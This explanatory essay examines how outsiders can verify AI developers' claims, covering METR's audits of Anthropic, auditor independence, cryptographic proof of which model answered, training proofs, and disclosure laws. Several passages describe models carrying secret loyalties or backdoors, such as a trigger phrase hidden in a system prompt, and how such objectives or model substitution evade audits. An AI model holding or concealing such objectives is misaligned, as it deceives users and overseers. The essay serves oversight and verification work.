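METR also compared this evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public version of the risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

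Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left readers with a more comfortable impression than the private report did. The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up research. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the longer assessment. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

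METR found the difference between the two versions of the report because it could read both. No test of a released model would have revealed it.

### What can a reader conclude from redacted evidence?

Anthropic had the right to redact private information from METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses at the start that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

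The redactions are poor evidence that Anthropic is hiding anything shameful. A company that has found a way to speed up its research would want to redact the method to keep it from rivals, and a company with something worse to conceal would also want to redact it. If, for illustration, 90% of innocent companies and 95% of guilty ones would have made such redactions, then someone who thought there was a 5% chance that Anthropic was guilty should raise that only to about 5.3%.

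Someone who gives METR's judgement no weight can still conclude from the public index that Anthropic has probably sped up, though by an uncertain amount. Someone who trusts METR can also accept "about twice as fast" as the opinion of competent people who saw more. Neither reader can check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and regrets that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, has also acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

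Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR published only the part of its case that it was allowed to, and is implying that the full case is stronger. METR probably does believe the full case is stronger, but the team was not unanimous, and readers cannot examine the unpublished part. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up. If so, something they saw changed their minds, which makes it less likely that they had decided on the conclusion beforehand.

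In both reviews of the August report, METR found the private evidence less reassuring than the public version, on monitoring in the first review and on the speed of research in the second. Readers can reasonably keep this in mind when they read Anthropic's next public summary, but it doesn't justify assuming that every redaction hides serious wrongdoing, especially since METR agreed in both reviews that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

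It is also not obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A slower rate would have kept its models further from the warning threshold, but a faster one could have attracted investors and supported what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already saying in public, that AI was speeding up AI research. People who think AI companies exaggerate the dangers as marketing will not be impressed that an evaluator working at Anthropic confirmed one of the company's own warnings. They would have better reason to believe the result if a second team, chosen by somebody else, had read the same redacted pages and agreed.

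### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Economists have measured what happens when companies hire their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

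The researchers took 473 factories and randomly picked 233 of them for a new system, leaving the others with the old one. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so that no factory could pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
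- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. They tended to report readings just below the limit regardless of actual emissions. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from the experiment attracting more honest auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

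The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and on whether anyone checks their work. We can't tell from it which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A second team could also repeat the auditors' measurements with the same instruments, whereas two honest teams looking for a hidden objective might disagree because the search is difficult. Random assignment works best with many qualified auditors, but very few organisations can currently audit a leading AI company.

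Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against the same conflict of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. They also call for an official body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accountants in the United States, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

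METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's operational independence is less clear, because any evaluator needs Anthropic's continued permission to assess its private records.

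*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

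Gyges is right that outside auditors lack power, and METR's account of an earlier project supports the worry that they are soft on companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot study with four companies, says that METR offered them a "silent exit option" and seldom contested redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but if a company can leave quietly, readers may see results only from companies that were content with how the study was going.

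However, Gyges was writing in September, before METR called Anthropic's case on misalignment "far from adequate" and suggested that the company's public wording was less informative about the speed-up than it could have been. An auditor that merely wanted to please Anthropic would have been much less likely to publish either criticism. Little evidence supports the suggestion that Anthropic invited METR to evade oversight, though a company with that aim would certainly prefer an auditor it could dismiss.

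Bayes' rule can show how much doubts about an auditor's independence matter. Suppose that an honest audit would clear 95% of innocent companies and 20% of guilty ones. These figures are illustrative and much better than anyone can promise today for audits that look for hidden objectives. A reader who starts with a 5% suspicion and is sure that the auditor is honest should lower it to about 1.1% after a clean report. If the reader sees a 30% chance that the auditor would clear the company whatever it found, the suspicion should fall to 2.3%. At a 90% chance, it should fall only to 4.6%.

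### When the government is the auditor

A government agency can have legal powers that a nonprofit lacks, and it does not depend on a company's goodwill. But it may have its own interest in what a model says. Dillingham and Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Bowman, a guest contributor, expect US agencies to search hard for models that secretly serve an AI company or a foreign state, because such models could harm the government. They see no such incentive for agencies under the president to look for a model that secretly serves the president or other senior officials.

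These officials also have ways to get such a model. The executive branch awards large contracts to AI companies, controls export licences for the chips they need, and can bring competition cases against them. A company that hopes for faster approvals or a better contract could also make its model favour the administration without being asked, as firms in other regulated industries have learned to anticipate what regulators want. The effects could spread widely, since officials and congressional staff use the same few models to draft memos and summarise bills.

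To show that administrations pressure technology companies, Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's efforts to get social media platforms to remove what it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found these efforts unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the efforts were lawful. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a more recent example. But the officials made their demands openly and Anthropic refused publicly, whereas a secret loyalty would require the company to agree and keep quiet.

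The argument is that the executive branch would fail to notice if a model were secretly loyal to a president. This is a good reason not to leave the search to the executive branch alone, but it is not evidence that any existing model has such a loyalty.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The team would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial models, which many officials use anyway. If such audits become routine, later denying auditors access would attract attention.

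They also think AI companies might welcome the arrangement, because a company pressured to plant a loyalty could reply that the auditors would detect it. At present that reply would be partly a bluff, because auditors often miss objectives that researchers have planted for them to find. Audits of commercial products would also miss a loyalty that existed only in a government version, such as Claude Gov, so the congressional team would need access to those versions too.

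Members of Congress have their own interests, and an audit team that depends on them for its budget might be slow to look for a model that flatters the majority party. The executive agencies would have good reason to look for such a model. A company that wanted to please both would have to get its model past two sets of auditors, each with a motive to expose flattery of the other's side.

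## Can a developer prove which model it runs and how it was trained?

Auditors examine one copy of a model, and a customer who reads their report has to assume that the same copy is answering questions today. The customer cannot confirm this by talking to the model, because they see only its text, and a cheaper or altered model can often write text that looks just as good. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of recognising a substitute from its answers and found the task difficult.

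Substitution is a practical problem too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 of which gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights. A provider might use a compressed copy to save money, so such a mismatch is hardly evidence of hidden objectives, but most customers would never have noticed it.

### A chain from the audit to the answer

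Cryptography offers a better way to identify a model, starting with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits to one file without revealing it.

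Suppose a developer wants to prove to its users that they are getting the model that auditors examined:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights and the full system prompt in a public log, which allows additions but no deletions.
2. Auditors receive the weights, compute the hash themselves and compare it with the log. They then search the model for hidden objectives and publish their findings beside the hash.
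3. Each answer comes with evidence that these weights produced it from the published prompt and the user's message.
4. The user's software checks that evidence against the log.

| Link in the chain | What it proves | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The developer has committed to one file | Commit to a model that it hardly uses, or to one with a hidden objective |
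| Audit | The auditors examined that file | Rely on the auditors missing the objective, or leave out an add-on that changes how the model behaves |
| Evidence with each answer | That file produced this answer from this text | Rewrite the answer afterwards, or slip in extra text beforehand, if the evidence doesn't cover those steps |
| User's check | The answer came from the audited model | Supply an app that reports success without checking |

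The evidence has to cover everything the model reads. If the developer's own search engine picks the web pages, an honest model can still give a slanted answer. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a developer could generate 50 answers to the same question and send the one that flatters its owner most, with genuine evidence that the audited model wrote it. To prevent this, the developer could commit in advance to the number that determines the random choices.

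### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. Anyone can check the signature on this statement, called an attestation, with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hashes with published ones.

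In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used this hardware to build most of the chain. The developer sends its encrypted weights to a sealed environment, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and test questions. Neither side sees what the other sent, so the developer can't prepare its model for the questions. The environment runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the weights, program and questions. When a user later sends a prompt, another environment loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the record. Otherwise it returns an answer with an attestation that links the model, the test score, the prompt and the answer.

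The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion weights on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second, while a graphics chip without the protection produced 202. The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but this leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. With that included, the paper's prices imply about 48 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. They tested the model with standard questions about general knowledge and toxic language, which would be very unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty.

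Users of this method must trust the hardware's manufacturer, since anyone who has the signing key can forge an attestation. They must also assume that nobody has broken into the sealed environment. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks, and a suspected developer may own the machines or have easy access to them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on hardware from different manufacturers, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. But one faulty product could then leak the weights.

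### Server software that anyone can inspect

An attestation identifies the software on a server, but someone still has to inspect that software to learn what it does. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, announced in 2024, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the hash of every version of the server software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers attesting to a listed version can read it. The servers have no remote login that staff could use to make unnoticed changes.

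Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after listing it in the log. A bad version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, though Apple could not remove it from the log unnoticed.

*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, objected that users get only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) partly answers this objection. The system now also runs in Google's data centres, on hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest manufacturer could not fake it alone. But Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

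Outsiders also need to check that the running program was built from source code they can read. They can do this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for its private AI cloud, and Google had published no source code for its own. Researchers can still study the compiled program, but this takes much more work than reading source code.

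Apple designed the system to protect privacy, so a researcher could confirm that the servers delete people's messages without learning why the model recommends one brand of phone over another.

Other AI companies are adopting similar hardware, again mainly for privacy. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all its server software so that auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. Google has had an outside auditor examine the design of its system for Gemini, and lists further attestation as a future step. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.

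Miller also describes recent break-ins at two smaller companies that sell attested services. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked properly but the software inside the sealed environment had a flaw. Four volunteer reviews of a third company's service since March, including one by Miller, had missed a weakness in the encryption. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. A genuine attestation gives little assurance unless someone competent has studied the program it identifies.

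### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in a chip manufacturer with mathematics. It lets a provider prove a statement without revealing the secret that makes it true. For a language model, the statement is:

There are weights W such that commit(W) = C and model(W, x) = y

Here *C* is the published fingerprint of the weights, *x* is everything the model read, and *y* is its answer. The user learns that the statement is true and nothing else about *W*.

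A huge calculation can be checked without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = D, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the multiplication the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare A × (B × r) with D × r, which takes only about 3n² steps. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*, so that each number in *r* can take any of *p* values, a wrong *D* passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate spot checks that also keep the matrices hidden. They often handle the model's other steps with public lookup tables, and they derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't pick numbers that would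 let a wrong answer pass.

Until recently, such proofs took far too long for a large model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The researchers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds on one graphics chip.

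Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that this commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of about 19 megabytes, which a user with an ordinary processor can check in about 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proof takes between 72 and 94 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model.

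Proving which model produced every answer would be too expensive, but a developer could give each user a signed record and let auditors choose later which answers it must prove. Proving one answer in 100 would still nearly double the computing bill. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if it had switched models for only one answer in a million, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it, so a user who feared being singled out would have to demand proofs of their own answers.

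The method assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the provider to solve and that the checking software is correct. Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees in a form that a computer can verify, but according to Pogorelec, it warns that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code might not match exactly. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes another system, designed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

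*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a valid proof shows only that an answer came from the weights the provider committed to. It doesn't show that those weights match any outside reference model, or that the provider used the amount of computation it advertises.

### Proving how a model was trained

Proving which weights produced an answer doesn't show where the weights came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early way to prove that too. The developer would give an auditor the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive, so the auditor would look for signs that this record is false.

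Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in a random order. A cheat could pick a convenient starting point or arrange the data so that an invented run seems to lead to the finished model. Choi and colleagues would therefore make the developer calculate the random seed, the number that fixes both choices, from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

*H* is a hash function, each *d* is one item of data, ∘ joins items end to end, and *r* is a number the developer picks. Changing one item changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data.

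The auditor can also use the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For an item *d* and saved weights *W*, the memorisation score is:

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score should rise sharply in the first copy saved after the model was supposedly trained on *d*. If it doesn't, the record is probably false. The auditor can then repeat a few suspicious stretches of training and compare the results.

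Choi and colleagues experimented mainly with GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. Their less intensive tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the training and exposed records that joined two different runs or contained invented copies of the weights. The tests were weaker against undisclosed data. When the team added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the memorisation test missed it, because an auditor can't test a model on text they don't know about. Repeating that stretch of training did reveal the addition, but Choi and colleagues concede that modest additions to a few stretches would go undetected.

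The method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own scored answers, because the developer can't commit to answers the model hasn't generated yet. It is therefore better at confirming most of a model's training data than at finding a secret loyalty, which someone could add with a small set of documents or a biased scoring rule.

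A zero-knowledge proof of the full training run would have to cover every adjustment of the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems and considers this impractical for large language models. One of those systems, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with about ten million weights. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, before accounting for GPT-2 being 12 times larger than the image model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) is more optimistic, but it mainly addresses how much computing power a developer used, which has little to do with a model's objectives.

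Trusted hardware could attest to a training run instead, though the tools are immature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists one such tool, AICert, which was still in development in August 2025, and advises against using it for real systems.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves what score those weights get. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, they estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds to make and under half a second to check, based on separate measurements of the model's parts.

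Someone who suspects favouritism could use this for a matched-names test. The score would be the difference between the model's results on texts about its owner and on the same texts with comparable people's names substituted. Because the auditor picks the names after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can't adjust the model to pass. The auditor wouldn't need to see the weights, but would still have to guess where the favouritism shows up. Liang and colleagues say that such a certificate should not be read as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

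### What open weights and published prompts add

A developer can also release the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then compute the hash, run their own copy and search it with white-box methods. Researchers can use the released weights to check other providers' versions, as they did with the 31 Llama services. But *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) points out that the largest models need more hardware than most people have. Most users therefore depend on a provider and need some proof that it runs the released weights. Those weights may also differ from the version in the developer's own app.

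Releasing a model's weights lets more people search for a hidden objective, but it doesn't ensure that anyone competent will try. The search is also hard, because weights can't be read like a document. CrowdStrike had R1's weights and still had to guess why training had led the model to write insecure code.

A published system prompt, such as xAI's, is much easier to check because anyone can read it. An attestation that the model received this prompt and nothing else from the developer would rule out an undisclosed instruction, but not a preference learned in training. A developer could even train a model to treat a harmless-looking phrase in the prompt as a signal to favour someone.

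### A verified model can still have a hidden objective

Even if every hash, attestation and proof is genuine and reliably shows users that the audited model is answering them, that model can still have a secret loyalty that the auditors missed.

In the earlier worked example, a clean result from a test that catches 60% of hidden objectives lowered a 5% suspicion to 2.2%. That calculation assumed the auditor had tested the model in use. If there is no proof of this, and a guilty developer has a 50% chance of supplying a harmless substitute, the suspicion falls only to 3.6%. If the test catches only 10% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 4.7% with the proof and 4.9% without it, so proving the model's identity adds almost nothing to a weak audit.

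The chain is much more useful against later changes. A hospital could refuse to use any model whose hash has not appeared in an audit report, so the developer could not swap in a new version without the hospital noticing. If an audit misses a hidden objective that researchers later find in the weights, a user who kept the attestations could show a regulator exactly which answers that model had written.

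## Which promises and disclosures are costly to fake?

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer, but not why the developer trained them that way. To learn the developer's reasons, the public mostly has to rely on what the company says. Some statements deserve more belief than others because a dishonest company would have a lot to lose by making them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

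Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome, as when two people carrying a sofa tell each other which way to turn. A company's denial of a secret loyalty is also cheap talk, but a guilty company doesn't want the same outcome as the public.

Promises can be just as easy to fake. At the end of September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a non-binding pledge to adopt more safety measures. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, says the pledge was apparently written in a hurry. A company that meant to ignore it could sign as easily as one that meant to keep it.

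The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can be believable even when everyone would like to send it. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. Each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 but the more productive ones only ½, perhaps because they find studying easier.

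Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't study if 2 − y < 1, so *y* must be more than 1. More productive workers, who find studying half as hard, will study if 2 − y/2 > 1, so *y* must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though the education doesn't make anyone more productive.

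The signal works because it costs one group more than the other. A company could spend $50 million advertising its honesty, but a dishonest rival could buy the same advertisements at the same price. A promise or disclosure separates honest AI companies from dishonest ones only if:

cost to an honest company < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest company

The dishonest company's extra cost is usually the risk of getting caught.

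### What a lie costs in California

If *p* is the chance that a company will be caught and punished for a false statement, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains from being believed, the penalty deters the lie when:

p × F > G

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most capable models. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misstating whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

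If the attorney general had a 10% chance of discovering a lie and winning the full $1 million, the expected penalty would be $100,000, which would deter only lies worth less than that to the company. Even if discovery were certain, a lie worth more than $1 million would be profitable. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in more than $1 million a day.

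Lawmakers had considered much larger penalties. They cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier state bill, SB 1047, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

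| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 10% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | $1 million | $100,000 |
| SB 53 in an earlier version | $10 million | $1 million |
| SB 1047, for a model that used $1 billion of computing | $100 million | $10 million |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $20 billion in turnover | $600 million | $60 million |

*The chance of punishment, the computing cost and the turnover are illustrative, and the laws punish different things.*

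If a lie would bring in $20 million, only the European penalty is large enough to deter it. A company caught lying would also lose customers and face lawsuits, including from investors if its shares are publicly traded. At a 10% chance of exposure, the fine and these losses would have to total more than $200 million to deter the lie, and a single violation of SB 53 would add at most $1 million. At a 1% chance, they would have to total more than $2 billion. Making exposure ten times as likely therefore deters lying as much as making the penalty ten times as large, which is a good reason to pay for audits and protect whistleblowers.

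SB 53 exempts false statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. This protects a company that denies its model has a secret loyalty because it doesn't know that an employee put one there. The exemption is sensible, because without it an honest company might disclose nothing for fear of being punished for its mistakes.

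### Who can check, enforce and withdraw a promise?

AI companies make five main kinds of commitment about how they and their models will behave.

| Commitment | Who can check it? | Who can enforce it? | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification or constitution | Anyone can check visible behaviour, but only staff and auditors can check training | Consumer protection authorities, if it misleads customers | Yes, by editing it |
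| Safety framework | Staff and auditors | California's attorney general | Yes, but it must publish important changes |
| Safety case | Anyone who can see the evidence behind it | Usually nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Yes |
| Corporate purpose clause | Directors, and shareholders who sue | Large shareholders | Yes, with shareholders' approval |
| Contract term | The customer, if the contract gives enough access | The customer | Not until the contract ends, unless it allows changes |

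Some published specifications are directly relevant to hidden objectives. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. Publishing such a rule is easy, so it is weak evidence that the company trains its models to follow it. But if matched-name tests show that a chatbot favours its owner, a company that has publicly ruled this out can't call it a design choice. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so customers for those models should ask which rules apply.

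A safety framework is a company's plan for judging how dangerous its models are and deciding what precautions they need. Under SB 53, large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year. They can weaken it, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

A company can also leave its framework unchanged but reorganise the people who apply it. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident and hazard database, records that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August. Other staff may have taken over the work, but people who trusted the framework because of that team had less reason to trust it afterwards.

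Following a safety framework when doing so is expensive is better evidence of a company's intentions than publishing one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company that ignored its tests would have been less likely to give up the sales. But fear of lawsuits could have led to the same decision, and shelving the launch is hardly evidence about secret loyalties.

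A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is harder to fake than a slogan because its claims have to be consistent with each other and with the test records. But a reader who can't see those records has to trust the company's account of them, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports showed.

Purpose clauses are the hardest to enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or at least $2 million worth if the company is listed on a stock exchange, can sue to enforce this duty. A user who thinks a chatbot is serving its owner instead of humanity has no such right. The stated purposes are also so broad that a company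 could defend almost any decision as good for humanity in the long run. When it restructured in 2025, OpenAI made some more specific commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are in a better position than users to enforce them.

A contract can come closest to Spence's example. Suppose a hospital asks a developer to guarantee that it has not deliberately trained its model to favour anyone, and to pay $50 million in damages if the guarantee proves false. The developer expects to make $2 million from the contract. If a guilty developer has a 10% chance of exposure, signing would cost it $5 million on average, so it should refuse. If an innocent developer has a 0.1% chance of wrongly losing in court, signing would cost it $50,000 on average, so it should accept. If the guilty developer's chance of exposure were 1%, its average cost would fall to $500,000 and both would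 sign.

The guarantee covers only what the developer did deliberately, because nobody can yet promise that a model has no hidden objective. A careful company might refuse to make that broader promise because it is honest about the limits of its tests. Most people also can't negotiate such a guarantee, since standard consumer terms usually disclaim guarantees and let the company change the service.

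### What must companies disclose?

No disclosure law in California, New York or the EU explicitly requires a developer to declare whether its model has a secret loyalty.

Under SB 53, developers must publish a report with each new model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses. An intended use, such as writing software, is different from an objective, such as making money for the owner. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A hidden loyalty that could help someone attack a power grid might meet this definition, but a chatbot that quietly promotes its owner's tax policy falls far short of it.

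Anthropic's public claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low would probably count as a statement about catastrophic risk. If so, California could punish the company for making the claim while knowing it was false. But the public can't see all the evidence the state receives. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used only internally.

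New York's RAISE Act imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk. The amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules. The regulator might use those powers to ask about objectives, but it is not committed to doing so.

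The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering intended objectives. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can ask to see. It must cover what the model is designed to optimise for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the training data came from. For models on the market before that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the European Commission fine providers from 2 August 2026, including for supplying misleading information. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly postpone rules on high-risk uses of AI, rather than these duties.

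A voluntary code of practice adds detail for the most powerful models. Companies that follow its safety chapter tell the AI Office which principles each model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which subjects it should refuse, and what its system prompt is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

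A signatory that had secretly trained its model to favour its owner would therefore have to mislead a regulator that can impose large fines, so faking the disclosure could cost more than faking a blog post. But the AI Office would have to discover the omission before it could fine anyone, and the public sees at most a summary. The AI Act separately bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This ban could apply to some secret loyalties, but it doesn't require developers to disclose them.

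The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order can't repeal those laws, but Congress can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

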